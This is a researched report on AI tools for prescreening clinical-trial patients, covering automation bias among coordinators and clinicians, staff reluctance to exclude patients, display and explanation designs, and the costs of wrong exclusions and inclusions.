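The protection was incomplete. When the software was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff without it, which Parikh attributes to automation bias. Staff also did worse than the software would have done alone when it was right but they were skeptical. Parikh calls this confirmation bias, which means giving more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. The two accounts don't include how often either problem occurred, so they can't show which caused more errors.

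A gain of five percentage points is also modest for each chart. The interim analysis scored 13 facts per chart. If the final analysis did the same, coordinators with AI got an average of about two-thirds of a fact more right per patient, and still got about three wrong. Winship Cancer Institute quotes Parikh's estimate that the improvement could let a busy cancer center screen 10 to 20 more patients a week. But the study used old, anonymous charts, so nobody in it could be offered a trial. Two coordinators did all the reading in the interim analysis. If the final analysis also relied on so few people, its results partly reflect their personal habits.

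Mendel.ai paid for the study. Winship Cancer Institute states that the company had no role in its design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. But according to a disclosure list from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, Parikh owns Mendel stock, has advised the company and has received research funding from it through an institution. These interests are a reason to want an independent repeat of the study. They are less of a reason to doubt the unfavorable findings, since a company gains little from a study in which its product saved no time and, when used alone, did worse than staff.

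### Extracted facts and overall labels

The study measured how accurately people extracted facts from charts, not whether they accepted an overall label of "ineligible". Syfrah's *NCT06561217* (2024), another copy of the registration, defines the main outcome as the share of facts that exactly matched a reference set, averaged across charts. Two or three clinicians prepared that set without knowing which group had read which chart. On this measure, a coordinator could score well on a chart and still reach the wrong decision about the patient, or get several facts wrong without changing the decision.

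Wrong facts can still lead to wrong exclusions. Suppose a trial requires a performance status of 0 or 1, and a patient scored 2 in January, when she had pneumonia, and 1 in April, after she recovered. If the software extracts the January score and the coordinator copies it, the coordinator will rule her out. Parikh's results make this kind of mistake plausible, particularly for performance status. They don't show how often coordinators would accept the word "ineligible" on its own. Coordinators could well accept it more often than a wrong fact, because a single word gives them less to check than a list of facts.

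Fang and colleagues come closer to testing overall labels, though with clinicians instead of coordinators. Two clinicians at the National Cancer Institute each judged 100 patients against nine trials. Each had TrialGPT 2.0's output for half of the patients and worked alone on the other half, which gave 900 judgements with AI and 900 without. The researchers counted severe errors, which confused the top category, "highly recommended", with the bottom one, "low fit". The counts of wrong "low fit" judgements below are the published totals of severe errors minus the published counts of wrong "highly recommended" judgements.

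| Who judged | Wrongly "highly recommended" | Wrongly "low fit" |
|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 alone | 8 | 3 |
| Clinicians alone | 14 | 2 |
| Clinicians with TrialGPT 2.0 | 1 | 4 |

With the AI's help, clinicians made fewer severe wrong inclusions (1, down from 14) but more severe wrong exclusions (4, up from 2). The rise in exclusions could easily be chance, since it amounts to two more errors among the 118 pairs that belonged in the top category. The AI made only three such errors, so the clinicians can't have copied all four from it. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if the AI's output made clinicians more inclined to exclude patients. An evaluation that reported only the total would hide the rise, because severe errors of both kinds fell from 16 to 5.

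With the AI, the clinicians' average decision time for all nine trials also fell from 130 seconds per patient to 58, or from about 14 seconds per trial to between 6 and 7. These times exclude reading the patient's notes, so they aren't comparable with Parikh's 37 minutes. But if Parikh is right that careful checking used up the time the software saved, a site should be wary if its staff decide much faster with a tool, and would need to find out which checks they had dropped.

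### Whether experience protects coordinators

Coordinators who know their trials well may be harder to mislead than the participants in many experiments. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared 37 studies of people using AI systems, most of which explained their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Such workers earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did the kind of task they do at work.

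The survey also links automation bias to forecasting tasks, where the answer depends on things the data don't contain. Prescreening is mostly about the present, and a coordinator can often check the answer in the record. For both reasons, coordinators should be less prone to the bias than online workers making predictions about criminals.

Two experiments with clinicians suggest that this protection is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience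 helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists, doing their own job, rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath with several possible causes. On the parts of the cases where the AI was nearly always wrong, clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. With the AI's predictions in front of them, they were right 50% of the time. The share of needed treatments that they failed to give rose from 31% to 41%. (When the system withheld those predictions and left the decision to the clinicians, the share was still 42%, which matters for any design that relies on abstention.)

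Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. Jabbour and colleagues warn that the study was too small for firm comparisons between such groups. If the difference is real, it is a concern for prescreening, because many coordinators have less medical training than any of these clinicians. But coordinators may know a particular protocol better than a physician does.

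The survey's counts don't show how large the effects were, and the studies differ in many ways, so the counts can't outweigh these two experiments. A weakness of the experiments is that the AI was wrong unusually often. Nearly a third of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong, compared with about 2% of the exclusions in the 1,000-patient example. Rare errors do less damage overall, but they give a coordinator less reason to stay alert. A coordinator who has confirmed 40 exclusions in a row is in much the same position as the radiologists after their first ten correct suggestions.

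### Evidence first, or a human judgement first

One possible remedy is to show the coordinator the evidence before the AI's answer. The screen would display the criterion and the relevant passage, with its date, and the AI's answer would appear only after the coordinator had chosen "met", "not met" or "unknown". No trial-screening study seems to have measured the effect of this order. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, and that forming a view first can lead to more accurate decisions, but they give no effect sizes.

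Linking a label to the right page of the record may help staff catch errors, because it makes the label easier to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. But access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that staff will catch every error. Karim Galil, Mendel's chief executive, told Beaney of Clinical Trials Arena in 2024 that the company's software shows users the relevant part of the record and the evidence for its conclusions. Parikh's staff used Mendel's software and still followed some of its errors.

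Coordinators who see only the evidence the system selected also can't tell what it missed. In the earlier example of the man with the blocked bile duct, a coordinator who sees only the bilirubin result from March will agree that he fails. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that people who tire of reading long material may look only at the parts the AI has highlighted. When a patient's result on a criterion can change, the display should therefore list every result on record, or at least the most recent one, along with the passage the AI based its answer on.

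In a stronger version of the remedy, the coordinator judges the patient before seeing any AI output. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used this order throughout a set of experiments. In one, 20 doctors recruited online each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's choice and its stated confidence, and made a final decision. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

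The doctors still over-relied on the AI even though they made their own diagnosis first. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. Doctors with low trust also rejected more of the AI's correct diagnoses (68%, compared with 40% for the others), which resembles the skepticism among Parikh's staff.

These rates help show which of the two errors matters more for exclusions. Suppose a coordinator reads the charts of all 20 wrongly excluded patients in the earlier example and at first judges every one eligible. If the coordinator then gave way to the label as often as the high-trust doctors did, about five patients would stay excluded. At the lower rate, one or two would. If nobody opened the charts, all 20 would. The rates come from doctors diagnosing invented patients, so they are only a rough guide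 to how coordinators behave, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that getting someone to read the chart matters more than the exact layout of the screen.

In 27 cases that Fang and colleagues' tumor board considered between February and July 2026, clinicians looked for trials in their usual way while TrialGPT 2.0 made a separate list. The board then chose from both. Of the 54 trials it recommended, 37 came only from the AI, 8 from both and 9 only from the clinicians, so the board would have missed those nine if it had looked only at the AI's list.

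Not all nine were clear mistakes by the AI. In one case, the protocol required the cancer to have worsened on a particular drug with no other treatment since, but the patient had since received another treatment. TrialGPT 2.0 rejected the trial, as the protocol's wording required, but the clinicians kept it for discussion because it strongly matched the tumor's biomarker. A separate human search can therefore bring back patients who will fail formal screening as well as patients who were wrongly excluded.

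Judging first is slow. At 20 minutes per chart, reading all 875 exclusions in full would take about 292 hours, which would cancel most of the benefit of the AI system. If the coordinator judged only the deciding criterion, at two minutes per chart, it would take about 29 hours. That shorter check would catch a misread heart attack date but miss a second mistake elsewhere in the record.

### Explanations, pauses and the user's trust

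Most screening tools give a reason for each label, but the evidence that these reasons help staff catch mistakes is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors who always saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw only the answer and its confidence. The researchers had used GPT-4o to write an explanation for every possible answer, so wrong diagnoses also came with fluent arguments.

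Explanations worked better when they gave reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, and when people saw them only while their trust in the AI was high. Srinivasan and Thomason tested these counter-explanations, each with one or two reasons, on doctors and on members of the public answering science questions. When participants had rated their trust above 8 out of 10, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. When the assistant's stated confidence was too high, people with high trust did worse if they always saw counter-explanations than if they saw none.

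Explanations supporting the AI's answer also helped, but only when participants' trust was low (below 5), where they cut the rate of wrongly rejecting the answer by 13% to 31%. Such explanations could help in the cases where Parikh's staff doubted correct output.

In trial screening, a counter-explanation could show why an exclusion might be wrong. In the earlier example of the woman whose PIK3CA test never reached her record, the usual explanation would be "no PIK3CA mutation documented". A counter-explanation would add that the record contains no PIK3CA test at all, and that another hospital may have done one. The coordinator would then know to ask the woman's oncologist about a test done elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested such messages with coordinators.

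When members of the public had high trust in the AI, Srinivasan and Thomason made them wait ten seconds after seeing its answer before making a final choice, which also reduced over-reliance. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown to people with low trust before its answer appeared, made no useful difference. For 875 exclusions, a ten-second pause would add less than two and a half hours. But the participants could see the whole question while they waited, whereas a coordinator who sees only a name and the word "ineligible" would have no information to check the label against.

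The researchers also tried adjusting explanations to users' trust with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and members of the public. Among people with high trust, over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, but they still gave up their own answer for a wrong one in about two of every five such cases.

This method would be hard for hospitals to copy because it requires knowing how much the user trusts the AI at each moment. The participants reported their trust after every question, which few coordinators would tolerate for hundreds of patients. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's earlier interactions with the AI, but none reliably detected when trust was high or low. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's record, whereas coordinators rarely learn whether an exclusion was correct.

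The AI in these experiments was right 71% of the time and doctors working alone were right 74% of the time, so very high trust in it was a mistake. In the 1,000-patient example, by contrast, nearly 98% of the exclusions are correct, so a coordinator is usually right to trust them. Attaching a counter-explanation to every exclusion would cast doubt on 855 correct labels to draw attention to 20 wrong ones. Staff might soon ignore the warnings or become unwilling to rule anyone out.

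## When staff hesitate to rule a patient out

Some staff may be unwilling to rule patients out even when the label carries no warning. Reluctance to exclude means keeping a patient under consideration when both the label and the available evidence indicate that the patient is ineligible. It is the opposite of over-reliance, but the same coordinator could show both, accepting a wrong exclusion in one case and rejecting a correct one in another. No published study seems to have measured how often coordinators are reluctant to exclude.

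### Why nobody has counted the overrides

A direct measurement would record how often coordinators override an "ineligible" label, what they check after seeing it and how long they take. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *An Intelligent Trial Eligibility Screening Tool Using Natural Language Processing*. Twelve clinicians at a hospital in Taiwan judged four stroke patients against two eligibility checklists. They used the ordinary record system for two patients and, for the other two, a tool that marked each criterion "yes" or "no" and highlighted the relevant text. With the tool, the median accuracy score rose from 0.91 to 1.00 and the median time per checklist fell from 3.2 minutes to 2.4. But the results don't show how often the clinicians overruled the tool, or whether they treated a mark against the patient differently from one in the patient's favor.

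Tools in everyday use often don't show staff the patients they exclude, so staff have no exclusions to override. For *User Requirements for an Electronic Patient Recruitment System*, Stein, Blasini and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 trial staff at three German university hospitals who had used one of two recruitment tools for at least a month. Both tools listed only suggested patients. The emergency department tool in *A Real-Time Automated Patient Screening System for Clinical Trials Eligibility* also removed children whose age, vital signs or other coded data didn't fit a trial before ranking the rest for coordinators. When coordinators rejected a recommended child, they recorded the reason and the tool learned from it, but they had no such routine for children the tool had already removed.

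Staff tried versions of the German tools that had no button for adding a patient by hand, the only way to override an exclusion on such a list. None of them asked for one. They may not have been worried about wrong exclusions, or may never have thought about patients whose names they hadn't seen.

Callies and colleagues recorded the AI answers that staff corrected, which is the closest thing to a count of overrides. But we can't tell from it whether the system is too strict or staff are reluctant to exclude patients.

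### Three behaviors that look alike

Suppose a trial bars anyone who has had a stroke in the past six months, and an AI system labels a man ineligible because his record mentions a stroke. Three coordinators might each keep him on the list for a different reason:

- Anna sees that the note gives no date for the stroke, so she asks his neurologist. Her check is justified because the record is incomplete.
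- Ben sees a clear date from two months ago but doesn't trust software to read medical notes, so he goes through the whole chart himself.
- Carla sees the same clear date and believes it, but forwards the case to the investigator so that nobody can blame her if the exclusion turns out to be wrong.

In all three cases, a simple log would show an "ineligible" label and a patient who stayed on the list. Only Ben and Carla are reluctant to exclude in the sense defined above, since the evidence in front of Anna doesn't settle the question. A hospital would also need to help each of them differently, by getting Anna quicker answers from neurologists, showing Ben evidence of how accurate the system is, and giving Carla a clear rule about who is responsible for an exclusion.

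A better log would record the label, the coordinator's action, any missing fact the coordinator named, and whether the patient proved eligible. The table shows how each behavior should appear in such a log, using the earlier example in which 20 of 875 exclusions (2.3%) are wrong.

| Behavior | Labels that the coordinator questions | What the coordinator writes down | Patients kept who prove eligible |
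|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an incomplete record | "Ineligible" labels based on missing, old or unclear evidence | The fact that is missing | Well above 2.3% |
| Distrusting algorithms in general | Correct labels of both kinds | A general doubt, or nothing | Close to 2.3% |
| Passing the decision on | "Ineligible" labels, even clear ones | A referral with no specific question | Close to 2.3%, as the investigator usually confirms the label |

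The share of overrides that prove right means little without the false omission rate for comparison. If a coordinator keeps 60 of the 875 excluded patients and 12 prove eligible, 80% of the overrides were mistaken. But the coordinator still chose well, because 60 patients picked at random would include only one or two who were eligible. A manager who looked only at the 80% might tell the coordinator to trust the system more, and lose those 12 participants.

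Override rates should also be calculated separately for each label, using only the cases where the label was correct. In the example, 80 patients are correctly labelled eligible and 855 correctly labelled ineligible. A coordinator who rejects 8 of the 80 and keeps 86 of the 855 overrides about 10% of each group, which suggests general distrust of the system. One who rejects 1 of the 80 but still keeps 86 of the 855 doubts the system mainly when it excludes someone. Raw override rates would make this difference harder to see, because more than a third of the "eligible" labels in the example are wrong and a careful coordinator should reject many of them.

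Two small experiments could help explain why coordinators hesitate to rule patients out. A site could tell coordinators that some labels came from a colleague and others from software. If they questioned both equally, their caution would apply to exclusions in general rather than to algorithms in particular. A site could also test whether coordinators are avoiding blame by comparing referrals in weeks when the coordinator's name appears in the log with referrals in weeks when it doesn't.

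The wording of a referral is also informative. Kern's system automatically emails the investigator a list of ambiguous cases with the data needed to classify each one, then uses the reply to reclassify the patient. Each question concerns a particular gap. If coordinators also had to name the gap, referrals without one would be easy to spot, although an experienced coordinator may sometimes have a sound doubt that doesn't fit into a form.

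Studies rarely collect this information. For example, the published accounts of Parikh's study don't show whether staff who doubted correct output distrusted the software or had seen a real gap in the chart.

### Why staff keep patients in consideration

*The Truth Is, We Must Miss Some* (La Rosa, Vaterkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what staff think. It draws on 2023 interviews with 25 people involved in cancer trials in France, including ten oncologists who led trials and five clinical research assistants, whose work resembles that of coordinators. The interviews covered how staff screen patients now and what they would want from automation. None of the interviewees was reacting to an actual AI label, so their answers show why staff hesitate but not how often.

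Some clinicians described keeping patients they expected to fail screening. La Rosa and colleagues call these "compassionate" inclusions and link them to criteria on which doctors often disagree, such as how well a patient functions in daily life. One oncologist found it hard to turn a patient away on a feeling, without an objective reason, and said, "We know it won't pass, but we still put them in." This doesn't quite match any of the three behaviors above, because the doctor passes the decision on apparently to spare the patient rather than to escape blame. One interviewee suggested replacing the functioning score with objective measures, which would give the doctor a reason to offer the patient.

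An incomplete record is a better reason to hesitate. An oncologist told La Rosa and colleagues that a trial typically has about 60 criteria, and that the report of the meeting where specialists discuss the patient won't cover them all. Coordinators are used to looking elsewhere for the rest. *Clinical researchers' insights on key data for eligibility screening in clinical studies* (Idnay, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of research staff about the information they need for prescreening. The survey covered questions put to patients and caregivers as well as medical records. An AI system that reads only the record lacks whatever a coordinator would learn by asking them.

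Records also lag behind events. Most of the seven coordinators who used the emergency department tool complained that its recommendations came late. The researchers suspected that doctors were filing their notes late, so a child who arrived with asthma might not appear on the list for an asthma-related study until hours later. A child's absence from the list may therefore mean only that the doctor hasn't filed the note yet, and a coordinator who has just heard the child wheezing has good reason to ignore the list.

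Eligibility can also change after the label appears. Leach, Klusty and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching*, designed their system around this, so it suggests steps that could make a patient eligible later. A coordinator who puts a patient with a temporary problem on a watch list accepts that the label is right today. But if the software offers only "eligible" and "ineligible", the coordinator has to override the label to keep the patient in view, and the override would appear in a log as disagreement. One of Stein and colleagues' interviewees asked for a "soft" exclusion criterion that would leave the patient on the list with a warning. For instance, if a trial excluded people with a certain diagnosis, the software would flag everyone who had ever had it, and staff would check whether it still applied.

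The investigator's authority gives coordinators another reason to hesitate. La Rosa and colleagues' interviewees regarded the investigator as responsible for the whole screening process, and developers usually design their tools on that assumption. Fang and colleagues leave final decisions about referral, screening and enrolment to clinicians. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which presents another matching system, advises against using such tools to deny patients a clinician's review unless a person verifies the result or the patient can appeal. In interviews by Hassan and colleagues, which Qian summarizes, clinical professionals saw the ability to override an AI system as a safety feature they wouldn't give up. A coordinator who refers a doubtful exclusion to the investigator may therefore be following the rules. Referring an exclusion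 looks like blame avoidance only when the evidence is clear and the site lets coordinators act on it.

Coordinators on trials that are short of participants also have a motive to keep anyone who might qualify. Poor recruitment accounts for 36.7% of the randomized trials that stop early, according to figures that Fang and colleagues cite. In some French hospitals, research assistants go through every patient's file as a last resort when a trial is failing to recruit. The pressure varies between trials. La Rosa and colleagues were told that early-stage cancer trials, which have few places, usually fill without difficulty, while large late-stage trials sometimes struggle. Other incentives discourage recruitment. French doctors get no reward for discussing trials with patients, and a hospital that refers a patient to a trial elsewhere loses income. No study seems to have tested whether coordinators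 who are behind on their targets exclude fewer people.

Finally, staff may not get a second chance with a patient they exclude. The average visit to the emergency department lasted 3.4 hours, after which the child went home or moved to another ward. French clinicians wanted to tell patients about trials early because a patient who heard about one later might already have joined another study, and because some cancers progress quickly. Staff can still catch a wrongly kept patient in later checks, so some hesitation to exclude makes sense if losing a participant is much worse than doing an extra check.

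### Staff who exclude too readily

In the best direct comparison, a trial screener erred on the side of excluding patients, although these reasons suggest that staff should err on the side of keeping them. Syed and colleagues compared their Texas system, adapted from the original TrialGPT, with the screener, who reviewed 55 of the same patients by hand. Expert reviewers judged 11 of the 55 eligible.

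| | Eligible patients found (of 11) | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Ineligible patients wrongly included (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener working by hand | 4 | 36.4% (15.2% to 64.6%) | 1 |
| Adapted TrialGPT | 9 | 81.8% (52.3% to 94.9%) | 3 |

The screener judged only 5 of the 55 patients eligible, wrongly including one and wrongly excluding seven. (The counts are calculated from the published percentages.) A screener who was reluctant to exclude patients would have wrongly included many. Syed and colleagues explain that manual reviewers who were short of time and unsure tended to exclude borderline cases, but this is an interpretation, since the paper doesn't give the screener's reasons for each exclusion.

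The difference is large but rests on very few patients. The tool and the screener judged the same 11 eligible people, so the comparison depends on the patients they disagreed about. Even if the tool found all four patients the screener found and five others, the most favorable split for the tool, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. With only one screener, one trial and one clinic, the result could also reflect one person's habits.

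Syed and colleagues picked the 55 patients because the tool had scored them as moderate or strong matches. This didn't inflate the tool's sensitivity, because the 55 included all 11 eligible patients from the full group of 149, so none had been left out for a low score. The selection did leave out 94 patients who were presumably easier to exclude, so the screener worked on a harder list than usual and might miss a smaller share of eligible patients on an ordinary one.

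The published totals don't show whether the screener would have caught the two eligible patients the tool missed. The four patients the screener correctly included might contain both of them, one or neither. If neither, the screener's review would have added no eligible patients to the tool's list, and if both, the screener and the tool together would have found all 11. A future study could answer this by publishing how the human and AI judgements overlap.

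Other evidence shows people missing or turning away eligible patients. The German doctors in Krückel and colleagues' study, for example, missed some. A French research assistant who rechecks the patients discussed at specialists' meetings told La Rosa and colleagues that doctors had overlooked many eligible patients: "Depending on the study, more than half." This is one person's estimate, but it fits an oncologist's admission that doctors can't keep every open trial in mind.

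*Understanding the perspectives of recruiters is key*, a synthesis of interview studies with people who recruit for randomized trials, found that some chose not to approach eligible patients. They were uncomfortable with the criteria, worried about burdening the patient or believed that one of the treatments was better. One doctor preferred to give younger patients a particular treatment immediately rather than enter them in a trial that might assign them the other one. Staff make these decisions after an AI label appears, but someone who already doubts that a patient belongs in a trial may be quick to accept an "ineligible" label.

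### How both patterns can hold

A person can be reluctant to exclude the patients they think about and still miss many others without noticing. The French oncologist who sent unsuitable patients forward knew them and would have had to explain a refusal. That kind of reluctance doesn't help patients whom doctors forget at a busy clinic, because nobody makes a decision about them. The San Antonio screener's situation was in between, because the screener decided about every patient but, as far as the paper shows, worked from charts and never had to tell anyone no.

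Who does the work after a decision may also affect how readily staff rule a patient out. A French oncologist who passes on a doubtful patient usually leaves the detailed chart review to a research assistant, while a coordinator who does the whole review adds to their own work with every patient they keep. If people are more reluctant to rule a patient out when someone else does the extra work, doctors would keep too many patients and overworked coordinators too few. This would explain both results, but it is a guess based on two quite different studies.

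Staff preferences also vary by trial. Coordinators told Goodwin and colleagues that a tool should focus on finding every possible candidate when a trial has rare inclusion criteria, but that they would prefer it to narrow the list when the inclusion criteria are common and there are many exclusions. The same person might therefore push to keep a patient with a rare mutation but rule out a patient with diabetes whose eligibility is doubtful.

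Staff can insist on a manual check and carry it out in full without reviewing any exclusions. All of La Rosa and colleagues' interviewees in France wanted the final review to stay manual, but the full chart review there comes after prescreening, so it covers only patients who have passed. Stein and colleagues' interviewees in Germany considered a manual check crucial even if the suggestions became more accurate, but staff there checked the names on a list of suggested patients.

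Five of the German interviewees complained that the lists contained too many unsuitable patients, and two that too many eligible ones were missing. Staff who see only the suggested patients rarely learn of a missing one, so the complaints don't show which error was more common. Coordinators in Goodwin and colleagues' focus groups worried about both errors, but they were looking at a prototype and hadn't yet spent months removing unsuitable patients from its lists.

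How a site displays exclusions could therefore change how staff respond to them. A coordinator who sees a patient's name with a reason and a date may hesitate over the exclusion, but won't know there is a decision to make if the software leaves the name off. Sites that start showing exclusions should expect more overrides, and shouldn't assume the increase means staff have lost confidence in the system.

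### What hesitation costs when the label is right

Most of the patients whom staff hesitate to rule out will be ineligible, because most exclusions are correct. In the earlier example, a coordinator who kept 60 excluded patients for review and spent 20 minutes on each would need 20 hours. If 12 proved eligible, each would have taken 100 minutes to find, which many sites would consider worthwhile. If the coordinator had no particular reason for choosing those 60, the same 20 hours would turn up one or two eligible patients.

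Better displays could make manual reviews much faster. *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, 2025) reports that filling in the screening form with AI-generated explanations cut the time for a manual review from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. At that speed, the coordinator could recheck all 60 patients in 43 minutes. But nobody can read a cancer patient's chart in 43 seconds, so the reviewer has to rely largely on the AI's explanation and again risks accepting its mistakes. The figure also comes from cases that the system had set aside for a person, so checking its firm exclusions might take more or less time.

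Emergency department coordinators who were busy with one child could also miss the chance to enrol another who was about to leave. After the tool reduced their screening time, they screened an average of 29.6 patients a week for each trial, up from 25.8 in the same period a year earlier, and enrolled 3.0, up from 2.7. The rise in enrolment was statistically significant for only one of the six trials, so the benefit is uncertain. Still, rereading the records of children whom the tool has correctly excluded would use up some of the time it saves.

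The harm is greater if nobody settles a patient's eligibility before they hear about the trial. A patient with advanced cancer may spend weeks hoping for a treatment the protocol never allowed them to have. For trials that require a particular mutation, French interviewees said most patients need a new biopsy or fresh analysis of an old one. Ruling out an ineligible patient at prescreening would avoid the testing and the wait.

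When coordinators send investigators every difficult exclusion, the investigators may start to review them less carefully. A statistician told La Rosa and colleagues that people stop looking at alerts after too many unsuitable suggestions, and the same could happen with referrals. An investigator who receives 60 cases and confirms the label in 58 has little reason to read the next 60 closely, and could easily approve a wrong exclusion that the coordinator had questioned.

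## What a wrong exclusion and a wrong inclusion cost

How far a coordinator should trust an "ineligible" label depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A wrong inclusion gets more expensive the longer it goes unnoticed, because each stage of screening costs more than the last. A wrong exclusion stops the process immediately, so the patient and the trial lose whatever they would have gained if the patient had continued.

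### Wrong inclusions from prescreening to enrolment

Suppose an AI system labels a man eligible for a phase I cancer trial but misses a note that he has started taking a blood thinner, which the protocol forbids. If the coordinator finds the note while reading his chart, the mistake wastes about 20 minutes. If nobody finds it until formal screening, he will already have discussed the trial with his family, signed the consent form and had scans and blood tests. If nobody finds it at all, he will take the trial drug alongside the blood thinner and could bleed.

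Prescreening takes little staff time per patient, but the time adds up. *Effort required in eligibility screening for clinical trials* estimates that screening cost more than $90,000 a year, although this includes time spent on patients who went on to enrol. The research nurses in *Recruitment principles and strategies for supportive care research in pediatric oncology* needed about two minutes per chart, but an estimated 98 minutes for each patient they recruited.

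Formal screening can cost far more, especially when it requires a special test. Many Alzheimer's trials accept only people with raised levels of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, and measuring it takes a PET scan or a sample of spinal fluid. *Predicting Amyloid Burden to Accelerate Recruitment of Secondary Prevention Clinical Trials* reports that one prevention trial, A4, scanned 4,486 people to find 1,323 with raised amyloid. *Considerations for biomarker strategies in clinical trials investigating tau-targeting therapeutics* cites a charge of up to $8,000 per scan. At that price, the 3,163 scans that ruled someone out would have cost up to about $25 million. Most of those scans weren't mistakes, since ordinary medical records don't show amyloid levels, but scanning a patient whom staff could have ruled out earlier costs just as much.

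Screen failures can also harm patients. In *A Case-Control Study Brings to Light the Causes of Screen Failures* (2016), Kempf, Lemoine and colleagues reviewed 1,293 patients who had consented to phase I trials at Gustave Roussy, a cancer center near Paris. Of these, 192 (15%) failed screening. Their screening lasted a median of 14 days, and Kempf and colleagues warn that patients can deteriorate while they wait without treatment. A patient who fails may also take up a place that somebody else could have used. Only 9% of the patients who failed were later offered a place in another phase I trial, compared with 29% of similar patients who had enrolled. Failing may not have caused that gap, because the patients who failed tended to have more advanced cancer already.

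Better prescreening would have prevented only some of these failures. Of the 182 that Kempf and colleagues analyzed in detail, 84 (46%) happened because the cancer had progressed, meaning the patient had become less able to function or scans had found new tumors. Another 23 patients withdrew consent, and 30 had unsuitable laboratory results. The center already turned away 70% of referred patients before consent, using their medical history and a blood test from the previous two weeks, so the remaining failures were probably hard to foresee.

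Kempf and colleagues also left out patients whose tumors lacked a required genetic change. *Access to early-phase clinical trials in older patients with cancer in France* reports higher failure rates, 28.5% for younger patients and 24.3% for older ones. The most common reason (41.2%) was a tumor that didn't meet the protocol's requirements. An AI system could catch some of these cases, but only if the hospital had already tested the tumor.

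Screen-failure rates also depend on what researchers count. In *Audit of screen failure in 15 randomised studies*, 3,815 of 7,481 patients (51%) failed screening, but 22% of those failures were people who declined the treatment. *Screening failure in systemic sclerosis randomized trials* found that the median rate was about 20 percentage points lower in trials with industry funding. A hospital can't treat its screen-failure rate as its AI system's rate of wrong inclusions, because many patients who fail screening were eligible on the day they got the label.

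A simple early check can still save staff a lot of work. A multiple sclerosis trial in the UK, MS-STAT2, put a short questionnaire on its website that screened out 3,080 of 4,605 people (67%), mainly because of their age or because they couldn't travel to a trial site. *Optimising recruitment in clinical trials for progressive multiple sclerosis* reports that the trial enrolled 27% of the people staff then considered by hand, compared with 18% in MS-SMART, a trial without the questionnaire. The trials differed in other ways, so the questionnaire may not explain the whole gap. Age and ability to travel are easy to establish, so a questionnaire about them will wrongly exclude fewer people than an AI system reading clinical notes.

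A wrong inclusion does the most damage if the patient enrols. Many exclusion criteria protect people for whom the drug would be dangerous. Ineligible participants can also make the drug's effect harder to detect. Suppose 5% of participants lack the mutation that a drug targets and get no benefit from it. The average effect shrinks by 5%, and the trial needs about 11% more participants to detect it (1/0.95² = 1.11). But a wrong label rarely leads to enrolment, because the error would have to go unnoticed at every later check.

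### What a missed patient costs

When the system rules out an eligible patient, that patient loses the chance to decide whether to join the trial. La Rosa and colleagues cite an estimate that 85% of US cancer patients don't know or aren't sure that they could join a trial, and that 75% would have considered it if they had known.

A wrong exclusion loses the trial a possible participant. If a system misses 20% of eligible patients and nothing else changes, recruitment takes 25% longer (1/0.8 = 1.25), and trials that recruit too slowly may close before they can answer their question. *Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States* found that 22.7% of cancer trials from 2007 to 2015 ended early, 34.5% of them because of poor recruitment, which is about 8% of all the trials. *Growth in eligibility criteria content and failure to accrue* found a higher share among trials affiliated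 with the US National Cancer Institute from 2008 to 2018, where 231 of 1,197 (19%) failed because of low recruitment. *The Outcome and Impact of Academic Cancer Clinical Trials* found that of 350 trials with Canadian sites that closed between 2015 and 2024, only 31 (9%) closed early, again most often because of poor recruitment.

These figures don't show how many trials closed because of wrong exclusions. A trial can enroll too few patients because staff missed eligible ones, because few were eligible, or because those invited declined.

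Hospitals usually can't tell which of these happened. Physicians interviewed for *Exploring implementation outcomes in the clinical trial context* said their sites recorded how many patients staff had approached, but could hardly measure how many eligible patients had come through the clinic. A manager can therefore look up how much time staff spent on unsuitable patients, but not how many suitable patients they never approached.

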